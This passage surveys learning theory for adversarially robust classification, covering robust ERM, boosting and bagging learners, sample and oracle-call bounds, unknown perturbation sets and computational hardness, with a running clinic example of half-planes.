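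There is no obvious way to use this scheme against test-time attacks. Applied to the inflated training set, it would store perturbed inputs, but the compression argument for robust risk allows only original training examples. The 2019 algorithm avoids this difficulty because running RERM on x accounts for every perturbation in U(x), so the algorithm doesn't need to record which one mattered.

### When no hypothesis is perfect

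The algorithm so far assumes that some member of the class has no robust error. For the agnostic setting, which drops this assumption, Montasser and colleagues adapted a reduction by David, Moran and Yehudayoff that turns a learner for the realizable setting into an agnostic one.

The learner first runs RERM on the whole sample and discards the examples on which the resulting predictor makes a robust error. The remaining examples form the largest part of the sample that some member of the class fits robustly. If the best line at the clinic makes robust errors on 60 of 1,000 patients, the learner keeps the other 940.

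It then boosts on the examples it kept, using the realizable learner as a weak learner. Let M be the number of examples with which this learner gets a robust risk of at most 1/3 with probability at least 2/3. For any weights on the kept examples, training the learner on M random draws according to those weights will probably produce a predictor with a weighted robust error of at most 1/3. At least one set of M examples therefore produces such a predictor.

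Boosting now weights whole examples, and it lowers an example's weight only when the new voter is right on every perturbation. With α = 1/8, after 1 + 48 · ln(940) rounds, or about 330, more than half of the voters are right on all of U(x) for each of the 940 patients. The final vote can make robust errors only on the 60 discarded patients, so it does at least as well on the sample as the best line.

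RERM could not serve as the weak learner in the agnostic algorithm. On the class that proper learners cannot robustly learn, its output can have a robust risk of 1/2 after training on a few examples, and boosting needs a weak learner that does better than that. In the realizable algorithm, RERM only had to do well on individually weighted points. The agnostic algorithm needs voters that resist the attacker on most examples, so each voter is itself a majority vote.

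The agnostic vote depends on M examples per round, and the number of rounds grows with ln n. A version of the compression argument that allows for training errors then shows that its true robust risk exceeds its training robust risk by at most order √((M·log²n + log(1/δ))/n). The proof also has to compare the training and true robust risks of the best hypothesis in the class. This is a single hypothesis that does not depend on the sample, so the comparison needs no uniform convergence. The resulting number of examples is of order

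(M/ε²) · log²(M/ε) + (1/ε²) · log(1/δ)

The realizable theorem bounds M by order d·d*·log(d·d*), so the agnostic bound is also exponential in d in the worst case. The dependence on accuracy is 1/ε², as in ordinary agnostic learning, but with extra logarithmic factors. Hanneke and Shaeiri point out that the reduction loses logarithmic factors even when the realizable learner is optimal.

### The cost of running the algorithm

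Montasser and colleagues designed the algorithm without considering computing time, and it is far too slow to use. Building the pool takes about n^d runs of RERM. Boosting then takes about n^(d·d*) time and memory, because it stores a weight for every point that survives the reduction. For half-planes, with d = 3 and d* = 2, a sample of 1,000 patients would require about a billion runs of RERM and 10¹⁸ weights, even if the constants in the exponents were 1. For a class with d = 10 and d* = 2,047, the number of weights at the same sample size would have more than 61,000 digits.

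For a neural network, each run of RERM would be a full round of adversarial training. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that boosting is also sequential. The weights in each round depend on the voters chosen earlier, so the rounds cannot run in parallel on extra machines. Later algorithms need far fewer runs of RERM.

Montasser and colleagues acknowledged that their rule might not be practical. They took the theorem as a reason to try other improper learners, such as bagging.

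## Bagging and the linear sample bound

In August 2026 Montasser proved that bagging does the job with far less data. The algorithm runs RERM on many random resamples of the training set and takes a majority vote, and it works for every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of perturbation sets. In the realizable setting, with probability at least 1 − δ, its robust risk is at most of order

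(d + log(1/δ)) / n

The bound no longer depends on the dual VC dimension. Setting the bound equal to ε gives a sample size of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, which a learner needs even without an attacker. No bound that covers all perturbation sets can be lower, because U(x) may contain only x itself.

The algorithm is short:

1. Pick a length t at random between n/4 and n − 1, and keep only the first t training examples.
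2. Draw t examples from these with replacement, so that some occur several times and others not at all.
3. Run RERM on this resample to get one hypothesis.
4. Repeat the first three steps N times, where N is of order d* + log(1/δ), and output the majority vote of the N hypotheses.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients on file and the random length t is 620. One voter is then trained on 620 draws, with replacement, from the first 620 patients. These draws contain about 392 different patients, and RERM fits a line to them. Textbook bagging has no random length t. Montasser adds it for one step in the proof.

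### Two earlier linear bounds

Breiman introduced bagging as a practical method in 1996. More than 25 years later, Larsen (2022) proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that, in ordinary realizable learning, a vote over ERM runs on random resamples has an error of order (d + log(1/δ))/n. This removes the factor of log(1/ε) that a single run of ERM can incur. Hanneke's 2016 learner had already removed it, but used about n^0.79 carefully overlapping subsamples, or about 57,000 for a million examples. Larsen's theorem requires 18 · ln(2n/δ) resamples, or about 345 for a million examples and δ = 1%, and each resample can be as small as 2% of the data.

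Larsen's proof starts with an idealised vote among classifiers trained on every possible resample, then shows that a few hundred random resamples approximate it well enough. At any fixed input where the idealised vote is clear, a few hundred classifiers will very probably give the same answer, so they err on only a small share of random inputs. This approximation is not enough against an attacker, who can search all of U(x) for an input where they err. A robust learner therefore needs its classifiers to match the idealised vote everywhere at once. Montasser keeps the idealised vote, but has to bound its robust risk with a different argument and use more classifiers to approximate it.

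The other precursor, *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021), did deal with test-time attacks, and got a linear dependence on d by making the task easier. The learner receives n training examples together with a batch of n test inputs that the attacker has already perturbed, and only has to label that batch.

At the clinic, the learner sees a perturbed point z and knows that the patient's real measurements x lie within γ of it. It looks for a line that puts every training patient's disc on the correct side and does not cut through the disc of radius γ around any test point. Such a line gives z and x the same label, so it makes exactly as many errors on the perturbed batch as on the original batch. The original batch is a random sample that the attacker had no influence over, so ordinary VC theory applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of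 errors is at most

(d · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n

With d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, this is about 1.5%. The same guarantee holds if the attacker perturbs the training inputs too.

The drawback is that the guarantee is measured against lines at radius 2γ instead of γ. The attacker can move a patient by γ towards the line, and the disc around the new point extends another γ. A suitable line is therefore certain to exist only if some line keeps a distance of 2γ from every patient, whereas the 2019 learner needs only γ. If no perfect line exists at radius 2γ, the guarantee is twice the best robust risk at that radius plus a term of order √(d/n), and more data does not remove the factor of two.

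This batch learner is proper, but it does not contradict the 2019 theorem, because the attacker has to commit to all the perturbations before the learner picks a hypothesis. For the same reason, the result does not convert into an ordinary learner. Without an attacker, one can do the conversion by hiding a single test input among training inputs that stand in for the rest of the batch. But an attacker who knows which input is the test input only has to find a perturbation that works there, which is much easier than fooling the learner on a large part of the batch.

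### One perturbation against a population of runs

Montasser's 2026 proof also relies on the attacker's commitment, but only as a device in the analysis. The real attacker is free to study the finished vote.

Imagine running RERM on every sample of size n that the distribution might produce. This gives a population of hypotheses, one for each sample S, and we can write h_S for the hypothesis from S. For an example (x, y), let a(x, y) be the largest share of this population that a single perturbation can fool:

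a(x, y) = max over z in U(x) of Pr over S [ h_S(z) ≠ y ]

The central step is to show that a(x, y) is small for most examples. It begins with a much weaker attacker than the real one, who fixes one perturbation φ(x) for each input x before seeing any training data. In the clinic example, φ might move every patient a distance γ to the right.

Against this attacker, robust learning is ordinary learning on shifted inputs. The error set of a hypothesis h contains the examples (x, y) with h(φ(x)) ≠ y. To shatter k examples with error sets, the class must produce every pattern of labels on the k points φ(x₁), …, φ(x_k). It can do that for at most d points, so the error sets have a VC dimension of at most d. RERM also fits the shifted training data perfectly, because it is right on every perturbation of each training example x, including φ(x). The classical bound for ERM therefore applies, and the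 share of the population for which RERM misclassifies φ(x) is at most of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor.

This bound is the same for every φ, so we can choose φ to be as harmful as possible by letting φ(x) be the perturbation of x that fools the largest share of the population. (If no perturbation attains the maximum, one that comes arbitrarily close is enough.) This φ depends on the distribution and on how RERM breaks ties, but not on any particular training sample, so it still counts as fixed in advance. With this choice, the share of the population that is wrong at φ(x) is a(x, y), so the average of a(x, y) is also at most of order d/n, up to the logarithm.

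To remove the logarithm, Montasser bounds the average of a(x, y)² instead. The square has a simple meaning. It is the probability that two hypotheses from independent samples are both wrong at φ(x). Such coincidences are rare, and recent work on ordinary learning had already measured how rare. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, split a sample into three equal blocks and run ERM on each. If the majority vote of the three is wrong somewhere, at least two of them are wrong there, and the probability of that is of order d/n without any logarithm. Applied to the shifted inputs, the same kind of bound says that the average of a(x, y)² is at most c · d/n for some constant c. By Markov's inequality, for any share θ,

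Pr over (x, y) [ a(x, y) ≥ θ ] ≤ (c/θ²) · (d/n)

Few examples, in other words, have a perturbation that fools a fixed fraction of the population.

The robust risk of a single run, which need not shrink as n grows, takes the maximum and the average in the other order:

- **Population:** average over (x, y) of the maximum over z of the share of samples S with h_S(z) ≠ y.
- **Single run:** average over (x, y) of the share of samples S for which some z in U(x) has h_S(z) ≠ y.

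In the second quantity, the attacker may use a different perturbation for each S, so φ would depend on S. The error sets then no longer form one class of VC dimension d, and the argument fails.

In the 2019 construction, the block built for n = 100 shows how the two can differ so much. The data come from 200 inputs, and for some choice of those inputs the expected robust risk of a run is at least 1/4. A hypothesis with a robust risk of exactly 1/4 fails on 50 of the 200. RERM can return it only if none of the 100 training examples is among those 50, and the probability of that is 0.75^100, or about 3 in 10 trillion. Each private point of that hypothesis therefore fools at most that share of the population. A hypothesis that fails on only one input can be returned in up to about 61% of runs, but an attacker can exploit it only at that input. Runs with a high robust risk can therefore be typical,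 but an attacker needs a different perturbation for almost every one of them.

### Leaving one example out

The learner has only one training set and cannot draw fresh samples from the population, so bagging resamples the training set instead. Montasser uses a leave-one-out argument to show that these resamples are good enough.

Suppose some member of the class robustly fits n examples, and example i is removed. Each possible resample of n − 1 draws from the remaining examples supplies one voter. If the majority vote makes a robust error on example i, then at some perturbation zᵢ, at least half of these voters are wrong.

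If we put example i back and make each resample from n − 1 draws from all n examples, a resample misses example i with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 1/e, or about 37%. The resamples that miss it have the same distribution as the earlier ones, so at least half of their voters are wrong at zᵢ. This means at least 1/(2e) of all the new voters, or about 18%, are wrong at zᵢ.

A resample from all n examples is also a random sample from the distribution that gives each example probability 1/n. The result about populations holds for every realizable distribution, including this one. With θ = 1/(2e), it implies that at most order d of the n examples have a perturbation that fools that many voters. If we leave out each example in turn, the vote therefore makes at most order d robust errors, however large n is.

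A new test example is like one that was left out. Any of n + 1 random examples is equally likely to be the test example, so a vote over all resamples of n examples has an expected robust risk of order d/n. This last step treats all the examples as interchangeable, so it does not cover a training set to which someone has added examples of their choosing, even correctly labelled ones.

### High probability and a finite number of voters

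The theorem is stronger than a bound on the expected risk. Using Markov's inequality to turn such a bound into one that holds with probability 99% would multiply it by 100. The theorem only adds log(100), about 4.6, to d. Montasser gets this from a technique that Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced in 2023. The length t is random because of this technique.

For each t from n/4 to n − 1, we build the idealised vote from the first t examples and test it on example t + 1. The vote is built without example t + 1, so each test gives an unbiased estimate of that vote's robust risk. The total number of robust errors in these 3n/4 tests is therefore unlikely to be far below the sum of the votes' robust risks.

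But the total is also unlikely to be large. If we know the first t + 1 examples but not their order, each is equally likely to have come last. By the leave-one-out bound, the test then fails with probability at most of order d/(t + 1). Summing these bounds from t = n/4 to n gives order d · ln 4, or about 1.4d, which does not depend on n. The average robust risk of the 3n/4 votes is therefore at most of order (d + log(1/δ))/n, with probability at least 1 − δ.

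The next step pools the voters from all the lengths. To leave some slack, Montasser counts a vote as failing on an example if at most 7/8 of its voters are right at some perturbation. The earlier arguments still hold under this stricter test, with a larger constant. If at most 3/4 of the pooled voters are right at some perturbation of an example, then at least 1/7 of the individual votes fail on that example. Otherwise, more than 6/7 of the votes would have over 7/8 of their voters right, and the pooled share would exceed 6/7 × 7/8 = 3/4. So the share of pooled voters that are right falls to 3/4 or less at most seven times as often as the individual votes fail on average.

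Computing the pooled vote exactly is infeasible, because a prefix of 250 examples alone has 250^250 ordered resamples. The algorithm instead draws N voters at random from the pool, picking a random prefix length and then a random resample for each. As in the 2019 proof, uniform convergence for the dual class guarantees that, with N of order d* + log(1/δ), the drawn voters' vote shares are within 1/8 of the pool's at every input at once. Wherever more than 3/4 of the pool is right, more than 5/8 of the N voters are therefore right, which is still a majority.

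The dual VC dimension enters only here, and it affects the number of RERM runs but not the number of examples. In the 2019 proof, every extra voter worsened the bound on the robust risk. Montasser instead bounds the robust risk of the pooled vote first, and that bound then carries over to the thinned vote without a new generalisation argument. Montasser also proved that some classes need about d* runs.

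### How much the new bound saves

The 2019 bound scales with d · d* and the new one with d, if we ignore constants and logarithms.

| Class | d | d* | Older factor, d · d* | New factor, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-planes | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Halfspaces in 1,000 dimensions | 1,001 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,001 |
| A class at Assouad's limit with d = 10 | 10 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 10 |

For the last class and a robust risk of 1%, the older bound is about 2 million examples and the new one is about 1,000. The older bound is larger by a factor of d*, the dual VC dimension, so the improvement is exponential only for classes where d* is exponential in d. For halfspaces, the bound improves from quadratic to linear in d. For half-planes, the improvement is small.

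These figures compare how the bounds grow, but they are unsuitable for planning a dataset because the constants in this line of work are very large. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's bound for three voters, in the easier setting without an attacker, is 10⁷ · (d + log(1/δ))/n, which gives no information unless n exceeds 10 million times d. They chose a simple proof over small constants, and the true constant may be much lower.

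The saving in computation is much larger. For half-planes and 1,000 patients, the 2019 algorithm needs about a billion runs of RERM to build its pool. Bagging needs a number of runs proportional to 2 + log(1/δ), regardless of the amount of data. These runs are also independent, so they can run in parallel. If a class has an efficient RERM algorithm and a moderate d*, bagging turns that algorithm into an efficient robust learner. The RERM requirement is a serious limitation for neural networks, because the theorem assumes exact RERM and adversarial training only approximates it.

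The result also shows that, in the worst case over distributions, protection against test-time attacks requires no more data than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This is consistent with the gap that Schmidt and colleagues proved for Gaussian mixtures in p dimensions, because their result is about one family of distributions that is unusually easy to learn without an attacker. The worst-case bound for halfspaces is of order p with or without an attacker, so the amount of data needed in the two settings can still differ greatly on easy distributions.

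### A second proof by counting

Hanneke and Shaeiri found the linear bound independently and published it in September 2026, slightly after Montasser. Their method, binomial bagging, keeps or drops each training example by a fair coin toss, runs RERM on the examples it kept, and repeats. AI systems contributed to both papers. Montasser used ChatGPT Pro and Codex while developing several of the ideas and proofs, and Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main technical ideas came from a long exchange with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.

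The proof of the leave-one-out bound uses only counting. Suppose some member of the class robustly fits all n examples, and RERM is run once on each of their 2^n subsets. The prediction with example i left out is the majority vote of the runs whose subsets omit it. Suppose this vote makes a robust error on the omitted example for q of the n examples, and for each of these let zᵢ be a perturbation where the vote is wrong.

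Half of all runs omit example i, and at least half of those are wrong at zᵢ. So for each of the q points, at least a quarter of all runs are wrong there, which means that runs are wrong at an average of q/4 points or more. At least 1/16 of the runs must therefore be wrong at q/5 points or more.

By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the class has at most (eq/d)^d patterns of errors on q points, once q is at least d. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^n / (16 · (eq/d)^d) of the subsets. But a run can be wrong at zᵢ only if its subset omits example i. All the subsets behind this pattern omit the same q/5 examples or more, and there are at most 2^(n − q/5) such subsets. Comparing the two counts gives

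2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (eq/d)^d

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially, and the inequality already fails at q = 60d. So q is less than 60d for any n and any perturbation sets.

This proof gives a bound with a usable constant, showing that the expected robust risk of the vote over all subsets of n training examples is at most 60d/(n + 1). For half-planes and 100,000 patients, the bound is 0.18%, and for a class with d = 10, about 60,000 examples bring it down to 1%. Like Montasser's pooled vote, the vote over all subsets is impossible to compute and has to be approximated with random subsets. The high-probability version that Hanneke and Shaeiri describe draws order d* + log(n/δ) subsets separately for each prefix length, so it needs far more runs than Montasser's algorithm.

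### The agnostic bound

When no member of the class is perfect, Montasser uses bagging as the weak learner in the agnostic reduction from 2019. This lowers the number of examples M that the weak learner needs from order d · d* · log(d · d*) to order d. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk exceeds the best in the class by at most order

√( (d · log²n + log(1/δ)) / n )

and the whole procedure takes order d* · (log n + log(1/δ)) runs of RERM.

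The factor log²n comes from the compression argument inside the reduction. At n = 10,000 it is about 85, which can make the bound on the excess risk about nine times larger. Hanneke and Shaeiri remove this factor by dropping both the reduction and the fixed majority rule. They use roughly the first two thirds of the sample to compute a score for every input. The score is the share of binomial-bagging voters that label the input 1, averaged over a range of prefix lengths. They then use the last third of the sample to choose a cut-off. For example, if predicting 1 whenever the score is at least 0.43 gives the fewest robust errors on that third, the learner outputs that rule. Choosing the cut-off well takes little data because it is a single number.

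Scores are useful here because a run of RERM can now be wrong even on examples that it has seen. On those examples, though, it makes no more robust errors than the best hypothesis for the full sample does. On the examples that it has not seen, Hanneke and Shaeiri fix one perturbation each, as in the realizable proof, and ordinary uniform convergence limits the extra errors. If R* is the best robust risk in the class, their learner exceeds it by at most order

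√( R* · (d + log(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + log(1/δ)) / n

When n is at least d + log(1/δ), this bound is at most of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n), and it is much tighter when R* is small. At R* = 1% the first term is a tenth of that size, and at R* = 0 only the realizable bound is left. Ordinary agnostic learning has a matching lower bound, so here too an attacker increases the worst-case number of samples needed by at most a constant factor.

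## How many robust training runs a learner needs

Bagging needs at most a constant factor more data than ordinary learning, so the main remaining concern is computation. Bagging takes about d* runs of RERM, and d* can be exponential in d, so it matters whether fewer runs would be enough.

To study this, theorists treat RERM as an oracle, a subroutine that the learner can call without seeing how it works. The learner submits labelled examples and gets back a hypothesis. It can base each call on earlier results and combine the hypotheses in any way, but it has no other access to the class. Theorists measure the learner's efficiency by the number of calls it makes.

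Apart from the calls to RERM, bagging takes only order d* · n steps, so in the realizable setting it is efficient if RERM is efficient and d* is moderate. For the agnostic setting, Montasser also requires an efficient way to check whether a hypothesis makes a robust error on a given example.

### Why d* − 1 calls can fail

Montasser proved that the dependence on d* is unavoidable in general. For every d and every sample size m, there is a collection of classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 with the following property. If a learner makes at most d* − 1 calls, then for at least one class in the collection, some realizable distribution leaves it with a robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. This holds even for improper and randomised learners.

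When d = 1, d* is 3, so by the theorem two calls are not enough. In this case, the points available to the attacker come in many blocks, all built the same way. Every point has a base label, 0 or 1, and at most one hypothesis gives it a different label. In each block, every hypothesis has one point that it alone labels 0 and another that it alone labels 1.

Shattering two points requires four hypotheses that split two against two on each point. Here, at most one hypothesis disagrees with the rest on any point, so d = 1. In any pattern of labels on three hypotheses, at most one label differs from the others, so some point produces that pattern. Shattering four hypotheses would require a point that splits them evenly, and no point does, so d* = 3.

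One hypothesis, chosen at random, is the target and never makes a robust error. Each example has a random block and a random label y, and its perturbations are points in that block with base label y. For each other hypothesis, there is a 2,999/3,000 probability that the perturbation set includes the point where only that hypothesis is wrong, so each has a robust risk of about 99.97%.

The class has 3,000^(m+1) hypotheses, or about 1.8 × 10³⁸ for m = 10, which is too many for a learner to identify the target from the training data. After m examples, about 3,000 wrong hypotheses on average fit the sample, and given the sample, each is as likely as the target. Two calls therefore return the target with probability at most 1/1,500.

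Suppose the calls return h₁ and h₂, and neither is the target. In a block that did not occur in training, let a be the point that only h₁ labels 0, and let b be the point that only h₂ labels 1.

| Point | h₁ | h₂ | All other hypotheses, including the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two returned hypotheses give the same pair of answers at a and at b, although the correct labels are opposite. The construction also shuffles the names of the points separately in each block. The learner can find the two points that get the answers 0 and 1, but it cannot tell which is a and which is b.

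The attacker can use point a when the example's label is 1 and point b when it is 0. As far as the learner can tell, the correct label for either point is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Any predictor is therefore wrong about half the time, however it combines h₁ and h₂.

This argument could have a gap, because RERM may break ties in a way that depends on the shuffles, and its choice of hypotheses could then reveal something about them. But for m = 10, two answers carry at most about 254 bits, while the construction has about 88 million blocks, each with its own shuffle, so the learner gains almost nothing on a typical new block. After allowing for every such gain, Montasser gets an expected robust risk above 0.49. Since the risk cannot exceed 1, it is above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

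A third hypothesis, which labels a as 1 and b as 0, would resolve this. A majority vote of any three different hypotheses is right on every perturbation, because at most one of them is wrong on each.

For larger d, the construction allows up to B = 2^d − 1 dissenters at a point. A learner with at most 2B hypotheses can still fail, because half of them may dissent at a and the other half at b, so that each hypothesis again gives both points the same label. At d = 10, a learner can therefore fail even with 2,046 calls. With 2B + 1 = d* different hypotheses, the dissenters at each point are always a minority.

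The theorem holds for any sample size, but only because the class is chosen after the sample size. On the class built for m = 10, a learner with 12 examples could usually find the target in one call, since the expected number of wrong hypotheses that fit all 12 is 1/3,000. The bound also assumes that the learner cannot inspect the class directly. A learner that could would output the base labels without making any calls. Learning a class with a large d* does not always take many calls, because the number of calls also depends on the attacker's perturbation sets.

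### Three runs are enough without an attacker

In ordinary PAC learning, three calls to ERM are enough to achieve optimal error, up to a constant, for every class of finite VC dimension. In *Majority-of-Three*, Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) proved that a majority vote of three ERM hypotheses achieves this in expectation. Their high-probability bound exceeded the optimal one by a doubly logarithmic factor. They conjectured that a better analysis would remove this factor, and Rawal and Zhivotovskiy removed it in June 2026.

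The vote of three works because a random input rarely falls where two of the voters are wrong, but an attacker can search for such a point. In Montasser's class with d = 2, three hypotheses can dissent at the same point, so unless one of the three voters is the target, an attacker can fool all of them at once on more than 99.9% of examples. For this class d* = 7, and even six calls can fail.

### Building a robust learner from an ordinary one

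RERM has to account for every perturbation of every example, which most training software does not do. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) shows how to build a robust learner from any ordinary PAC learner whose possible outputs have a finite VC dimension. The paper first assumes that each input has at most k perturbations and that the algorithm can list them.

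The method uses two boosting loops, one inside the other. The inner loop takes a small part of the training set, adds all the perturbations, and boosts the ordinary learner until a majority vote labels every point correctly. This does the job of RERM, although the vote may lie outside the class. The outer loop boosts these votes over the whole training set. Each loop takes order log(nk) rounds, so the number of calls to the ordinary learner is at most of order

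(log n + log k)² + log(1/δ)

The number of examples doesn't depend on k. Up to logarithmic factors, it is of order d · d*²/ε, where d and d* now describe the set of predictors the ordinary learner can return.

The dependence on k is mild for small perturbation sets but severe for images. In the earlier example of colour images, log₂ k is about 615,000, and its square is about 380 billion. Listing the perturbations is impossible at this size. The algorithm can avoid the list if it can draw perturbations at random in proportion to their boosting weights, but it still has to make the calls.

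The number of calls must depend on k in any reduction of this kind. The same paper proves that, for some attackers with k perturbations, every reduction needs at least log k / log(2/ε) calls on some class, even if the ordinary learner's outputs have a VC dimension of 1. The bound applies to samples of up to k⁹/8 examples. With ε = 1% and as many perturbations as in the image example, it is about 80,000 calls. A gap remains between log k and (log k)², but the result shows that ordinary learners cannot match RERM, for which the number of calls does not depend on k.

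### Unknown perturbation sets and the Littlestone dimension

Sometimes nobody can write down U(x), for example when it should contain every change to an image that a person would not notice. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies learners that have only an attack oracle. The learner submits a predictor and a labelled example, and the oracle either returns a perturbation that the predictor gets wrong or confirms that none exists. Adversarial training works similarly, except that real attack software can miss perturbations.

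The 2020 paper showed that an ordinary ERM learner with such an oracle can require k attack calls, even for a class of VC dimension 1. Online learners, which label inputs one at a time and see the correct label after each prediction, do better. An online learner's mistake bound is the largest number of errors it can make on any sequence that some member of the class labels perfectly.

The best possible mistake bound is the Littlestone dimension of the class. Its definition uses binary trees with an input at each branching point and two branches below it, labelled 0 and 1. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which, for every path from top to bottom, some hypothesis in the class gives all the labels along that path. An opponent can force any deterministic learner to make that many mistakes by walking down the tree and declaring every prediction wrong.

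A threshold rule on a line labels a point 1 if it lies on one side of a cut-off. A class of 1,024 such rules has VC dimension 1 but Littlestone dimension 10, because an opponent can halve the remaining rules ten times, as in binary search. If every real number is a possible cut-off, the halving never ends and the Littlestone dimension is infinite. Half-planes also have infinite Littlestone dimension, unless the clinic records its measurements to a fixed precision.

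CycleRobust, the simplest algorithm in the 2021 paper, goes through the training set with an online learner and calls the attack oracle on each example. Whenever the oracle returns a perturbation, the online learner updates its predictor using that perturbation and the correct label. The algorithm stops after a full pass without a successful attack. Every successful attack is a mistake by the online learner, so if the Littlestone dimension is 10, there can be at most 10 successful attacks. With 1,000 examples, the algorithm then needs at most 11 passes and 11,000 attack calls.

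CycleRobust needs on the order of (L + log(1/δ))/ε examples, where L is the Littlestone dimension. L can be far larger than d, so Montasser and colleagues also adapted the 2019 boosting algorithm, replacing RERM with CycleRobust. This reduces the number of examples to order d · d*²/ε, up to logarithms, which does not depend on L. But the number of attack calls becomes L multiplied by 2 to a power of order d² · d*², again up to logarithms. Even for d = 3 and d* = 2, with all constants and logarithms dropped, the factor multiplying L is 2³⁶, or about 69 billion.

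Bagging removes this exponential factor because it needs only about d* robust training runs instead of a huge pool. CycleRobust can carry out each run. Montasser states that the number of attack calls falls to L times a polynomial in d and d*. The 2021 paper had posed this bound as an open problem, along with the harder goal of a polynomial in d alone.

The factor L cannot be removed in general. For n threshold rules, every learner needs at least order log n attack calls, which is the order of L, even if it knows the data distribution exactly. The proof gives each threshold its own perturbation set, and the learner has to find out which one the attacker is using. For an arbitrary class the known lower bound is much weaker, of order log log L, but it still implies that no class with infinite Littlestone dimension can be learned in this model. Thresholds on the real line are such a class, so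 they cannot be learned in this model, where U is unknown, even though they are easy to learn robustly when U is known.

The guarantee has to be narrower when the attack software is imperfect. The 2021 paper gives an algorithm that needs on the order of L examples and L calls to the attack software, up to logarithmic factors, but it protects only against future attacks by the same fixed software. If the attacker adapts, the learner can update after each successful attack, and at most L attacks then succeed in total.

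### Parallel and sequential training

Training time depends on whether the runs can happen in parallel, as well as on how many there are. With enough machines, bagging takes about as long as one run of RERM, but boosting has to choose its voters one after another.

Boosting is hard to speed up with more machines. If each weak hypothesis beats guessing by a margin γ, classic algorithms take order ln(n)/γ² rounds on n training examples. *The Impossibility of Parallelizing Boosting* (2023) proves that reducing the number of rounds below order ln(n)/γ requires exponentially more calls to the weak learner. *The Cost of Parallelizing Boosting* (2024) shows that a booster needs either order 1/γ² rounds or a number of calls exponential in d, the VC dimension of the weak learner's hypothesis class.

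The earlier robust learners show this trade-off. The 2019 algorithm could do all its runs of RERM in parallel before boosting starts, but there are about n^d of them. The 2020 reduction makes far fewer calls because it trains voters only as needed, but it has to make those calls one after another.

Bagging avoids the trade-off because it uses a stronger subroutine. The lower bounds for boosting assume only a learner that does somewhat better than guessing, whereas in the realizable setting RERM returns a predictor that correctly classifies every perturbation of every example it receives. Montasser still boosts over bagged votes in the agnostic setting, so some of the work is sequential. Hanneke and Shaeiri don't use boosting even there, so all their runs can proceed at once.

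### When a single run is intractable

All these counts treat a run of RERM as one step, but for some classes no efficient algorithm can perform RERM. Halfspaces are the best understood case. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) gives an efficient RERM algorithm for them in the realizable setting. The algorithm needs a procedure that takes any point z and either confirms that z is in U(x) or returns a hyperplane separating z from U(x). Such procedures exist for the usual norm balls. If U(x) is not convex, the algorithm can replace it with its convex hull, because a halfspace that labels every point of U(x) correctly also labels every point of the hull correctly.

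The algorithm works because the solutions form a convex set. If two weight vectors both give halfspaces that are right on every perturbation, so does any average of the two. The ellipsoid method can search such a set efficiently, as long as each failed guess comes with a constraint that it violates, which here is a perturbation that the guessed halfspace gets wrong. The paper also shows that an approximate version of the separating procedure is necessary, because without one even checking efficiently whether a halfspace makes a robust error is impossible.

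This efficiency depends on the realizable setting. With arbitrary label errors, learning halfspaces is intractable even when there is no attacker and the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing. This affects the agnostic version of bagging because it starts by running RERM on the whole sample. If the label errors are random, however, the 2020 paper gives an efficient robust learner for halfspaces under the usual norm-ball attacks.

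Slightly richer classes are hard even when a perfect hypothesis exists. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) studies classifiers that take the sign of a quadratic polynomial. Without an attacker, these are efficiently learnable in the realizable setting. When an attacker can change every coordinate by a small amount, finding one with a robust risk below any fixed constant under 1/4 is computationally hard. In p dimensions, an efficient algorithm exists if the learner only has to protect against a radius smaller by a factor of order √(log p). Since RERM would solve the exact problem, it must be intractable for this class, and making fewer calls to it does not help.

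A different learner could in principle succeed where RERM is too slow, but not on every task. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) constructs robust classification tasks that need little data but are intractable for statistical query algorithms, which use estimated averages over the data instead of individual examples. Finding any robust classifier is hard in these tasks, so allowing improper output does not remove the difficulty.

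## Which classes need an improper learner

Every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, but some require an improper learner. Many problems have a proper learner, and some have no learner at all. The VC dimension alone does not determine which of these cases a problem falls into, because that depends as much on the perturbation sets as on the class.

| Hypothesis class | Attacker | VC dimension | Proper learner | Improper learner |
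|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-planes | Moves an input by at most γ | 3 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| All predictors | Replaces any input with any other | Infinite | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The 2019 class with private errors | Moves an input by at most γ | 1 | Can fail | Succeeds |
| Predictors that may choose either label wherever two discs touch | Moves an input by at most γ | Infinite | Can fail | Can fail |

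### Problems with a proper learner

RERM is enough whenever the robust loss class has a finite VC dimension. One such case is when no perturbation set contains more than k points. The perturbation sets of n examples then contain at most nk points, and by the Sauer–Shelah lemma the class can label these in at most (enk/d)^d ways. The labels determine which examples a hypothesis gets robustly wrong, so the robust loss class can shatter the n examples only if

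2^n ≤ (enk/d)^d

This condition fails once n exceeds order d log k. For half-planes, the largest n that satisfies it is 34 when k = 100 and 78 when k is a million. A single run of RERM therefore needs order d·log k/ε examples in the realizable setting, up to further logarithmic factors. Montasser credits this bound to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, whose first version, from 2018, grew as k·log k. In 2019 Montasser and colleagues reduced the dependence to roughly log k with an improper learner. They did not know whether a proper learner could match it, but RERM, which is proper, was later found to do so.

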